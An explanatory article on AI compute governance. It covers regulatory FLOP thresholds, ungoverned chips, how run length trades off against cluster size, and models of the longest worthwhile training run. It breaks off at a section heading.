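# Longer training runs on small ungoverned clusters and the limits of run duration

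## Background: training compute, ungoverned chips and run length

Companies train large AI models on thousands of specialised chips over weeks or months. The chips are expensive and few firms can make the best ones, so several researchers have proposed enforcing rules on AI through the hardware. Governments would keep track of the chips, and the chips would record or limit what their owners do with them. No such scheme would cover every chip. An actor with a modest number of ungoverned chips cannot train as fast as a leading company, but can let a training run continue for much longer, perhaps for years. The more this extra time makes up for having fewer chips, the smaller the clusters the rules have to cover.

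### Training compute and how to count it

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, in a long series of small steps. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in all those steps. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP) and written in powers of ten because the totals are so large; 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros. FLOP measures an amount of computation, but it is easily confused with speed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws from the Washington think tank CSIS, glosses the unit as operations per second. The difference is especially important here because slower hardware can reach the same total by running longer.

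Four quantities multiply to give the total:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × run length

A chip's peak speed is how fast it could run if it never had to wait. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, which peaks at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Analysts convert other chips into H100-equivalents so they can add up different kinds of hardware. For example, Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a listing from a research group that tracks AI hardware and models, reports that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026. Together they came to 2 million H100-equivalents, or about two and a half per chip.

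Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a run achieves. It is always below 100% because chips in a large cluster spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, one H100 performs about 1.2 × 10^22 operations in a year (own arithmetic). Run length is the calendar time from the start of a run to its end, including any time the chips are idle.

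A training run begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict a vast body of text and other data. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Leading developers have put more weight on reinforcement learning since about 2024. Throughout the run, developers save checkpoints, copies of the run's state from which they can resume after a stop. Without checkpoints, a fault in the twentieth month would erase all the training done until then.

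### Why regulators count it

Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. Epoch AI calls training compute "a useful proxy" for capability. Heim and Koessler (2024) start from the same link in *Training Compute Thresholds* and add that higher capabilities bring higher risks, because many of them serve harmful purposes as well as useful ones. Compute is also practical to use in rules because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test.

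Training compute is only a rough proxy for a model's abilities, though. Shavit's proposal for policing large training runs, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), conceded that nobody could yet reliably predict from compute which particular abilities a model would have. The compute needed for a given ability also falls each year as methods and data improve, a trend called algorithmic progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) estimates that it falls about sixfold a year. To compare runs from different years, researchers therefore use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If this estimate is right, a run of 10^24 FLOP with next year's methods is equivalent to one of 6 × 10^24 FLOP with this year's.

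Legislators have nonetheless set their thresholds in unadjusted FLOP. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026), covers models above 10^26 FLOP, and New York has adopted the same figure. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a much lower threshold in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24.

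Both legal thresholds remain in force but could change. The European Commission describes its threshold as "currently under review", and it has had the power to enforce its rules on these models since 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In California, the Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year, starting by January 2027, on whether to change the law's definitions, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). There is pressure to revise the thresholds partly because a fixed threshold covers more models as training runs grow. CSIS cites Epoch AI estimates that, in May 2026, three models exceeded 10^26 FLOP and about fifteen lay between 10^25 and 10^26. There is also pressure because better methods let capable models stay below a fixed threshold, a weakness that the Carnegie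 Endowment (2025) pointed out in SB 53.

The thresholds also count compute used for reinforcement learning. SB 53's, for instance, covers pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. None of the thresholds depends on how long a run takes, so a run that reaches 10^26 FLOP crosses California's whether it takes five weeks or five years. But a government can only apply a threshold to runs it knows about. A company with customers and a public profile will usually report its own runs. To find out about anyone else's, a government needs some way to monitor how chips are used.

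### Chips that report and chips that do not

Hardware-enabled governance is the general term for building monitoring, or some degree of control, into chips and the trade in them. Under different proposals, a chip might report its own activity, reveal its location, or stop working at full speed unless its owner renews a licence.

Shavit worked out the reporting version in the most detail. At random moments, the chip's firmware, the low-level software that runs it, would pause the work and copy the part of the model's weights then in memory. It would store a short fingerprint of that copy where the owner could not alter it. The owner would keep a record of every training run, including the data, settings and intermediate checkpoints. Inspectors would then pick chips at random, read the fingerprints and check that the recorded training runs could have produced them. A false record should fail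 this check, and a missing record would count against the owner. Inspectors would need to know which chips exist, so the design also tracks each chip from the factory onwards. The firmware mechanism has a modest precedent, since Nvidia once used a similar one to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics chips.

Scher and colleagues focus more on finding the hardware. The coalition of states they propose would look for existing chips using sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers. It would then move the chips into monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access.

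The method works only on chips that have the right features or whose location the authorities know. Ungoverned chips are those outside any registration, monitoring or on-chip control, and they can end up ungoverned in quite different ways.

Many ungoverned chips predate the rules. Shavit noted in 2023 that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his system requires, and that governments might be unable to retrofit or locate them. The stock has grown a lot since then, as the figure of 800,000 TPUs in a single quarter suggests. Most of those chips are presumably in large data centres that nobody is hiding, so inspectors could find them. But each year without a rule adds to the number of chips that governments would later have to track down.

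Other ungoverned chips come from a supply chain that the rule-makers do not control. Huawei makes its own Ascend AI chips and uses them in a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI estimates to have 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI site. The data centre's location is known, but foreign governments cannot put their firmware on its chips without China's agreement. Smuggled chips pose the opposite problem, because they may have every feature a regulator wants but be in a building that no regulator knows about.

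Some gaps in logging would be deliberate. Scientists use the same chips for climate modelling and other heavy calculation, and Shavit found no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish this work from AI training, so he accepted that some fraction of chips would have to stay exempt. He also left out consumer graphics cards, because they exchange data with one another too slowly to be efficient for large runs and because he thought policing people's home computers would be unacceptable.

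Shavit wrote that older chips, together with less efficient training on ordinary hardware, set "an implicit lower bound" on the size of training run his system could detect. He expected older chips to matter less as newer ones outpaced them, and hoped the most worrying runs would be too large to fall below the bound.

But the bound also depends on how long anyone would run the chips. The size of a training run is its total compute, and the number of chips limits only how fast that compute accumulates. For a thousand ungoverned chips, the bound is eight times higher if somebody would run them for two years than if nobody would run them for more than three months.

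### One example

If one actor trains a model on 8,000 H100s for three months, can another produce an equivalent model by training on 1,000 ungoverned H100s for two years?

Simple multiplication puts each run at 24,000 chip-months, or about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation (own arithmetic). That is well above the EU's threshold and 25 times the limit in the MIRI draft, but only a quarter of California's threshold.

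Small clusters could repeat some well-known training runs in one year. Shavit calculated how many H100s this would take if every chip worked at full speed. Repeating GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would take 10, and repeating PaLM, a much larger Google model from 2022, would take 82. At 40% utilisation, the numbers rise to about 25 and 205 (own arithmetic), which is still a small installation by industry standards.

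Uranium enrichment offers a parallel, which Shavit also uses. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs if the operator runs them for longer and connects them differently. Inspectors therefore need to know how long the centrifuges run and how they are connected, as well as how many there are.

However, the multiplication doesn't account for chips failing and aging over two years, or for the methods chosen at the start falling behind those other developers use by the end. A two-year run also gives other people a long time to notice it. Shavit calculated that stretching a run over more months barely helps its owner escape random inspection of registered chips.

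### Fixed and moving targets

Whether the slow run succeeds depends on its owner's goal. That goal may be a fixed target, meaning a set level of compute or capability regardless of what others do, or a moving target, meaning the best models in the world when the run ends.

Suppose a criminal group wants a model that can find exploitable flaws in software as well as Anthropic's Mythos, which drew the White House's attention in April 2026 because it had reportedly found thousands of them. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that reaching this fixed target takes 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. With 1,000 chips, the group gets its model after two years, 21 months later than it would with 8,000 chips, and the model is just as good at the task. The delay may make the model less useful, since software companies will have repaired many flaws by then, but the group still reaches its target. Algorithmic progress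 even helps the group if it can learn of new methods and adopt them, because the compute needed for a fixed level of ability keeps shrinking.

A company that wanted to sell the best model on the market would get all the compute it had planned from a two-year run on the same 1,000 chips, but by the end nobody would need its model. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues, the largest site will be about a third bigger at the end of a three-month run and nearly eleven times bigger at the end of a two-year run (own arithmetic). Site capacity is only a loose guide to the compute used for any one model, since developers also use their chips for research and for serving customers. Models have also been improving faster. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds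 that the best score on its index of model ability grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years measured as over the two before.

For a regulator, the same cluster can be dangerous as a source of one particular ability even if it is harmless as a competitor. Policy also partly determines how fast the best models improve. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would stop large training runs everywhere and restrict research into better methods, so the best lawful models would stay roughly as capable as they were when it took effect. A hidden run that would have fallen further behind every month in an open race would instead be catching up, and its owner would stand to gain more from running it longer if everyone else kept to the agreement.

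## How far extra months make up for missing chips

Because training compute is the product of chips, peak speed, utilisation and run length, halving the number of chips and doubling the run length leaves the total unchanged. At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 1.25 × 10^22 operations in a year. A run of 10^25 FLOP therefore takes 800 chip-years and a run of 10^26 takes 8,000, in whatever mixture of chips and years the owner has (own arithmetic, as is this table):

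| H100s at 40% utilisation | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 80 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 1 month |

The three columns correspond to the ban in the MIRI draft, the EU's threshold and California's threshold. A hundred chips can exceed the MIRI limit within a year, and a thousand can exceed the EU's. A thousand chips would not reach California's threshold until the middle of the next decade.

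A training run of 10^26 FLOP is also no longer small compared with those behind the best models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year used less, including some that advanced the frontier (reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Anthropic has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June. In ten months, 10,000 H100s could therefore match the training compute of most of the year's Claude models. Their owner would still lack Anthropic's training methods, which McCandlish credited with much of the recent improvement.

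In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the forum user backslashN took the announcement as bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One such proposal, Plan A, calls for publishing advances in training methods, assuming that governments monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. Vladimir Nesov replied in the same thread that the effect on such agreements depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's more capable Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods would cut this to a third. If so, 10,000 H100s would need ten months instead of two and a half years, and 1,000 would still need eight years (own arithmetic).

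### Utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic

Assuming that chips run at 40% of their peak speed may be too optimistic for ungoverned hardware. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15% to 35% for pre-training on the H800. Nvidia made this variant of the H100 for China, with the same peak speed but slower memory and slower links between chips. A thousand of these chips would take 11 months to reach 10^25 FLOP at 35%, and 26 months at 15% (own arithmetic).

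Reinforcement learning takes longer than pre-training for the same number of operations, because the model spends much of that stage producing answers, which keeps the chips less busy. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of at most 20% for this stage. If a developer does half the operations of a 10^25-operation run in pre-training at 40% utilisation and the other half in reinforcement learning at 10%, the thousand chips need two years (own arithmetic), four-fifths of it for reinforcement learning.

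Training with 8-bit numbers can shorten a run because chips multiply them faster than 16-bit ones, but the developer has to keep rounding errors under control. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, put the H100's 8-bit peak at 2 × 10^15 operations per second, about twice the 16-bit figure. With the same utilisation, a thousand chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in five months and 10^26 in four years. Denain and Wu use a lower 8-bit peak for the H800, about one and a half times the 16-bit speed, which would lengthen the 10^26 run to just over five years (own arithmetic).

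According to Nesov, the ratio is 4.4 on Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, though an actor relying on old or smuggled hardware is less likely to have those. Nesov also could not tell whether Anthropic's figure counted 8-bit or 16-bit operations. That alone makes the time another cluster would need to match it uncertain by a factor of about two.

### Repeating past models in one year

The one-year figures for GPT-3 and PaLM come from a longer list by Shavit, which also includes larger models that nobody had trained. The entries for those larger models are projections from Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model. Its developers found that the best way to divide a given amount of compute between a larger model and more text was to use roughly 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for every parameter (model weight).

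| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | H100s for one year at full speed (Shavit) | H100s at 40% utilisation (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 10 | 25 |
| Chinchilla | 5.8 × 10^23 | 19 | 48 |
| PaLM | 2.6 × 10^24 | 82 | 205 |
| Projected, 280 billion parameters | 9.9 × 10^24 | 314 | 785 |
| Projected, 1 trillion parameters | 1.3 × 10^26 | 4,030 | 10,100 |
| Projected, 10 trillion parameters | 1.3 × 10^28 | 412,000 | 1.03 million |

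Shavit assumed that each H100 performs 10^15 operations per second without pause and that the work divides perfectly among the chips. These assumptions are cautious for designing inspections, which have to catch even the most efficient violator, but they overstate what a real cluster could do by a factor of about two and a half.

As the last two rows show, a model with ten times the parameters also needs ten times the text, so training it takes a hundred times the compute. An owner who triples the run length can therefore train a model only about 1.7 times as large (own arithmetic).

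### What gets easier in a slower run

In the arithmetic so far, a chip-year counts the same in any cluster. In practice, a small cluster has some advantages, because dividing a training run among many chips is hard.

In each step of training, the model processes a batch of text and the chips calculate how every weight should change. The next step starts from the new weights, so the steps have to run in order. A developer can split a step by giving different chips different parts of the batch, different layers of the model or different slices of one layer. As more chips share the step, each does less arithmetic between exchanges of data, and eventually they spend more time waiting for data than calculating.

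In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model, utilisation for a three-month run on 2024 hardware starts to fall at around 10^28 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives a more precise figure of 2 × 10^28. At about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, three-month runs become impossible with any number of chips, because each exchange of data takes at least a few microseconds and there are too many steps to fit into the time.

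Both ceilings rise with the square of the run length. In the model, the number of chips that can work efficiently is proportional to the number of parameters, so the compute they deliver is proportional to parameters times run length. The compute needed for training is proportional to parameters squared, so the largest number of parameters that can be trained efficiently grows in proportion to run length, and the compute grows with the square of run length. A two-year run, eight times as long as a three-month run, would have an efficient ceiling 64 times higher, at about 1.3 × 10^30 FLOP (own arithmetic). Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that their estimates could be off by a factor of ten or even a hundred.

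An actor with a thousand chips gains almost nothing from the higher ceiling that a longer run allows, because a run of 10^26 FLOP is already 200 times below the three-month ceiling. Neither 1,000 nor 100,000 H100s would bring such a run near the limit. With batches of 4 million tokens, each step would last about 55 seconds on the smaller cluster and half a second on the larger one, while the unavoidable delays add up to roughly four thousandths of a second (own arithmetic from the model's typical values).

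Once slow links between chips become the bottleneck, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilisation to fall roughly with the cube root or the fourth root of the number of chips. An owner who then used an eighth of the chips would see utilisation rise by a factor of 1.7 to 2, and would need four or five times as long instead of eight (own arithmetic). Consumer graphics cards, which Shavit's scheme leaves unmonitored, therefore lose less utilisation to their slow links if their owner uses fewer of them for longer.

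Smaller batches may help too. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of how the weights should change, but beyond a point known as the critical batch size the extra accuracy is worth little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula that McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018:

improvement per step = largest possible improvement ÷ (1 + n/b)

Here b is the batch size and n is the noise scale, which marks where returns start to diminish. A batch equal to n achieves half the largest possible improvement. A batch ten times as large achieves 91%, so the developer processes ten times the text for less than twice the progress. A company in a hurry may accept some of this waste because larger batches let more chips work at once, but an owner who can wait does not have to. If the formula holds, very small batches would need half as many operations as batches of size n (own arithmetic). This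 twofold saving is an upper limit, because very small batches also leave chips underused.

### Memory and data

Training for longer does not reduce the memory needed for the model and its optimiser state, the running averages that the training procedure keeps for every weight. Epoch AI sees no barrier to training larger models for longer, provided that both fit in the chips' memory.

For ordinary models, training time usually becomes impractical long before memory runs out. Assuming 16 bytes per parameter for the weights and everything stored alongside them, and 80 gigabytes of memory on each H100, a hundred chips can hold about 500 billion parameters. Training a model of that size on the amount of text it needs would take those chips 24 years (own arithmetic).

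Sparse models need more memory because they have far more parameters for the same amount of arithmetic. They contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only some of them. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph divide the compute for a model of a given size by the number of experts. With 64 experts, the same hundred chips would finish training the largest model they could hold in four and a half months (own arithmetic, ignoring the memory needed for intermediate results). After that, extra time could only go into training the same model on more text, with diminishing returns. Memory therefore limits the smallest clusters most, particularly when they train sparse models, which make the best use of scarce arithmetic.

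Running for longer doesn't increase the supply of text either. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^25 FLOP needs nearly 6 trillion tokens and a run of 10^26 about 18 trillion, whether it lasts a month or eight years (own arithmetic). Sparse models may need more. In estimating the size of Claude models, Nesov considers 60 to 120 tokens per active parameter, which would raise the requirement for the 10^26 run to between 32 and 45 trillion. An owner short of text can generate more with another model, but on a small cluster that uses chip time that could otherwise go to training.

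### The experiments that do not happen

All these times assume that the chips are used only for the final training run. When AI companies develop a model, they use most of the chip time for work other than that run.

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development the year before, and about $2 billion on running models for users. Only about $500 million of the research and development spending went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to trial runs at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. The estimate is rough. It relies on press reports of investor documents, which included projections for the last quarter, and it assumes that the largest run, GPT-4.5, used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days.

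Denain and Wu repeated the analysis in March 2026 for MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that had published accounts before listing their shares. Final runs made up 22.6% of research and development spending on compute at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. The rest of the compute budget can grow even when the final run shrinks. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, including experiments, even though its final run was smaller.

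If the owner of 1,000 H100s split chip time between the training run and other work as MiniMax does, the whole programme, including the ten-month run to 10^25 FLOP, would last three and a half years. It would last six and a half years at Z.ai's ratio and more than eight at OpenAI's (own arithmetic).

These figures probably overstate what a determined imitator needs, since the companies were developing several products and exploring ideas for later ones. Denain and Wu expect followers to need fewer experiments because they can read publications, study the leading models and train on their output. The evidence for this is thin. MiniMax fits the expectation, but Z.ai does not. Excluding MiniMax's video models lowers its share to about 12%, though this somewhat understates the true figure.

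The owner could also skip the experiments and commit every chip to the run. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explained why companies avoid this in an interview quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*: "You want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing". If a bad choice of settings shows up only in the eighth month, the owner has lost eight months of training and has no spare chips to look for the cause while the run continues.

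A ten-month run on 10,000 H100s would occupy every chip of a developer who owns only that many, but a large company could run it alongside its other work. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and devoted roughly half of its compute that year to research and development. The run would occupy little more than 1% of that half (own arithmetic).

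An owner can preserve some progress in methods by reserving a small share of the chips for experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which progress in methods is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. With the same researchers, an owner who kept a tenth of the chips for experiments would make about 35% of the progress possible if all the chips were used for experiments, and the main run would take only 11% longer. Keeping half would preserve 73% of the progress but double the length of the run (own arithmetic). The exponents are assumptions, and the formula is least reliable for a cluster so small that a tenth of it cannot run a useful test. Still, it suggests that a sensible owner would hold some chips back, so the times in the first table are slightly too short even when everything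 works.

### What time can buy

A training run's total compute grows in direct proportion to its length, so extending a run from three months to two years on the same chips gives eight times the compute. Using 8-bit numbers might double that total, but owners of larger clusters can do the same. The switch therefore helps a small cluster reach a fixed compute target without closing the gap with a competitor.

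A training run that takes three months with all the chips it needs would take two years with an eighth of them and 25 years with a hundredth. Even the eightfold gain in compute from running for two years instead of three months adds less ability than the number suggests. Shavit, citing research on how models improve with scale, notes that a model's prediction error falls at best logarithmically as compute grows. Shavit therefore thought that missing a violation of less than double the limit might have limited consequences.

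## The published model of the longest worthwhile run

An owner who would need eight years to train a model on today's chips could instead keep the money, buy faster chips in a few years and train for less time. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a December 1999 paper by Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, works out when such a delay saves time. It assumes that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, a common form of Moore's law. Someone with a calculation that would take 40 months could start it at once, or "go to the beach for 2 years", buy a new computer and finish at about the same time. If the calculation would take longer than that, waiting two years would save time. If it would take less than 26 months, any delay would mean finishing later.

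Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, applied the same reasoning to AI. They concluded that developers of large models would be unlikely to train for more than 14 or 15 months, because a rival who started later with better chips and methods would overtake them. Epoch AI published the article and last revised it in May 2026.

### Why the best length is 1/g

In the basic version, a developer has a fixed sum of money and must have a model ready by a deadline T. The developer picks a start date S, spends all the money on chips that day and trains on them until T. Chips keep improving, so the computing speed that a dollar buys, written H, grows exponentially:

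H(t) = H₀ × e^(gt)

H₀ is the speed per dollar today, and g is the growth rate, the natural logarithm of the yearly improvement factor. If speed per dollar tripled every year, g would be about 1.10. By the deadline, each dollar has delivered the speed it bought multiplied by the time that was left:

compute per dollar = H(S) × (T − S)

A later start raises the first factor and lowers the second. To find the best start date, Sevilla and colleagues differentiate with respect to S and set the result to zero:

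H(S) × [g(T − S) − 1] = 0

H(S) is never zero, so the bracket must be. The best run length is therefore L = T − S = 1/g.

Suppose the developer plans a five-year run and considers starting a month later with the same end date. The delay shortens the run by a sixtieth, or 1.7%. If chips improve at the rate they did up to 2021, the same money will buy 2.3% more speed after that month, so the developer should wait. In a two-year run, a month's delay removes 4.2% of the training time and the gain is still 2.3%, so the developer should start now (own arithmetic). The gain and the loss balance when the run is 1/g long. If a run is longer than that, a rival with the same budget who starts later will have done more training by the same date.

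The rate g comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, which covers 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. Their speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, so g is about 0.281 and the best run lasts 1/g, or 3.6 years. (1/g is always 1.44 times the doubling time.) Speed per dollar doubled every 2.07 years for processors that AI researchers commonly used, and every 2.95 years for the best processors available in each month. Those rates would give limits of 3.0 and 4.3 years (own arithmetic).

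As an example, take an owner with enough money for 1,000 H100s and a deadline eight years away. Starting at once would just reach 10^26 FLOP. The table shows what the same money would achieve by the same deadline after a delay (own arithmetic, at 40% utilisation and g = 0.281):

| Wait before buying | Run length | Speed the money buys, relative to today | Training compute by the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
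| None | 8 years | 1.0 | 1.00 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 2 years | 6 years | 1.8 | 1.32 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 4.4 years | 3.6 years | 3.5 | 1.55 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 6 years | 2 years | 5.4 | 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 7 years | 1 year | 7.1 | 0.89 × 10^26 FLOP |

Missing the best length by a moderate amount reduces compute only a little. In general, a run half as long as the ideal delivers 82% of the maximum compute the same money could buy, a run twice as long delivers 74%, and a run three times as long delivers 41% (own arithmetic). "Longest worthwhile run" is therefore a slightly misleading name for 1/g, since a somewhat longer run is less efficient but still useful.

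The limit also applies to someone with no deadline who wants a fixed amount of compute as soon as possible, the case Gottbrath and colleagues solved. If a job would take N years on today's chips, and N is more than 1/g, the best delay is (1/g) × ln(gN) and the run then takes 1/g. An owner with money for 1,000 H100s would reach 10^26 FLOP soonest by waiting 2.9 years and then training for 3.6, which is about a year and a half quicker than starting now (own arithmetic).

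### Better methods and bigger budgets

Training methods improve while a developer waits, as chips do, and a company's budget may grow. These gains multiply, so their growth rates add, and the best run length becomes 1 divided by the sum of those rates.

Sevilla and colleagues took their figure for progress in methods from Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which tracked the compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019, the best methods needed 44 times less compute, which is a growth rate of 0.541, or about 1.7-fold a year. Adding the 0.281 for chips gives 0.822 and lowers the limit from 3.6 years to 1.2. The article's headline gives this as 14 to 15 months.

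The figure of 44 partly reflects waste in the original AlexNet run, which continued well after it had nearly reached its final accuracy. Without that waste, Hernandez and Brown would have found a 30-fold gain, which would lengthen the limit by only a month (own arithmetic). Sevilla and colleagues worried more that the data came from image recognition rather than language models. They called the rate of progress in methods the biggest uncertainty in their model and suspected that the true rate was higher.

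Sevilla and colleagues estimated the growth of budgets from the growth of training compute. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), a study of 121 milestone systems, found that the compute used to train such systems doubled every 17 to 29 months before deep learning and every 4 to 9 months afterwards. For large runs, they used a doubling time of 6.3 months, which is a continuous growth rate of 1.31 a year. They attributed 0.28 of this to better chips and the remaining 1.03 to rising budgets, which means spending grew about 2.8-fold a year. If chips improve and budgets grow but methods stay the same, the longest worthwhile run lasts 9.1 months.

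This calculation probably overstates the growth of budgets, because training compute also rises when developers train for longer. Sevilla and colleagues thought this effect was small. In 2025, however, Epoch AI estimated that longer runs had contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Reducing the growth rate of 1.31 by a third would raise the longest worthwhile run from 9.1 months to nearly 14 (own arithmetic).

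With all three kinds of progress, the rates sum to 1.85 and the limit is 6.5 months. Sevilla and colleagues first gave the limit as 2.5 months because of an error, which they corrected in June 2023, but the old figure still appears in their conclusion. They had already corrected the result for chips and budgets in September 2022.

### Adding chips during the run

The limits that include rising budgets assume that the developer buys every chip on the first day, so money that arrives later cannot help the run. Real developers may not face this restriction, since they could save a checkpoint, connect newly bought chips and resume training on the larger cluster. Sevilla and colleagues call this hardware swapping, although their formula keeps the old chips in use alongside the new ones.

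Let I(t) be the total money available by time t and I′(u) the rate at which new money arrives at time u. The compute delivered by the deadline then has two parts:

compute = H(S) × I(S) × (T − S) + ∫ H(u) × I′(u) × (T − u) du, with u running from S to T

The first part comes from the chips bought at the start, which work for the whole run. The second adds up the chips bought along the way, each of which works from its purchase until the deadline. When Sevilla and colleagues differentiate the expression with respect to S, the terms for budget growth cancel. This leaves L = 1/g, where g covers chips alone, so the limit is again 3.6 years.

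Suppose a company has $100 million now and expects another $100 million next year. If it can't add chips during a run, starting now means training without the second $100 million, so it has a reason to wait. If it can add chips, the second $100 million will buy next year's chips whether or not training has begun. The company then only has to decide whether to spend the first $100 million today or hold it until chips improve, the same choice a developer with a fixed budget faces.

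In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added the case in which methods improve as well, which Sebastian DeLorenzo had worked out. They assume that the developer can add chips but is stuck with the methods chosen on the first day. The whole expression for compute is then multiplied by A(S), the efficiency of the methods available at the start. Writing g_H, g_I and g_S for the growth rates of chips, budgets and methods, and G for g_H + g_I, the best length satisfies:

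(1 + g_S/G) × g_H × L + (g_S × g_I/G²) × (e^(GL) − 1) = 1

This has no neat solution, but with the 2022 rates a computer finds L = 10.2 months.

The longest worthwhile run for a developer who can add chips along the way is 10.2 months. This is longer than the 6.5 months for a developer who cannot add chips, because the developer no longer has to wait for a bigger budget before starting. It is shorter than the 1.2 years for a developer with a fixed budget, because chips added during the run must also use the methods chosen at the start, which makes starting early a greater disadvantage. In a 10.2-month run, the added chips would supply about 40% of the compute (own arithmetic).

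| What improves while the developer waits | New chips join during the run? | Best run length |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | No | 3.6 years |
| Chips and methods | No | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budgets | No | 9.1 months |
| Chips, methods and budgets | No | 6.5 months |
| Chips and budgets | Yes | 3.6 years |
| Chips, methods and budgets | Yes | 10.2 months |

The limits in the table vary widely, but the limit is below 15 months in every row that includes progress in methods. In this model, multi-year runs are efficient only if methods do not improve.

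### Newer inputs

In July 2025, Emberson and Edelman updated the calculation for Epoch AI as part of an estimate of when real training runs would stop getting longer. They used the version with better chips and better methods. By then, Epoch AI's estimate for methods had risen to threefold a year, with a 90% range from twofold to sixfold. Its estimate for chips was 1.35-fold a year, almost the same as in 2022. The formula gives:

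L = 1/(ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 1/(1.099 + 0.300) = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months

Emberson and Edelman estimate that the limit could be anywhere from 6.1 to 14.2 months, given the uncertainty in how fast chips and methods improve. Most of that uncertainty is about methods. If chips improve 1.35-fold a year, the limit is 12 months when methods improve twofold a year and under 6 months when they improve sixfold. Varying the rate for chips from 1.25-fold to 1.47-fold changes the limit by only a month (own arithmetic).

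Emberson and Edelman left out rising budgets because they believed that developers could, with some engineering effort, add newly bought chips during a run. This follows the 2022 argument that budgets stop mattering once developers can add new chips mid-run. They still accounted for improving chips because a developer who buys today gives up the chance to buy better ones later.

The May 2026 result weakens that argument, because budgets cancel out only when methods are not improving. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that spending grows 3.5-fold a year. With that growth and Emberson and Edelman's rates, DeLorenzo's equation gives a limit of 6.4 months instead of 8.6 (own arithmetic). A company whose budget is rising that fast should therefore train for less time than the 2025 update suggests, even if it can add chips at any time.

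Chips have also been improving faster than the update assumed. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025. If only chips improve, this rate lowers the limit from 3.6 years to 2.5. If methods also improve threefold a year, the limit falls only slightly, from 8.6 months to 8.0. If methods improve sixfold a year, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates, the limit would fall to 5.5 months (own arithmetic).

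*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) applies the formula to chips, methods and budgets together. At recent rates of 1.37-fold, threefold and 3.5-fold a year respectively, the longest worthwhile run is four and a half months. At the much slower rates the paper predicts under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, it is 740 days.

### What the limit assumes

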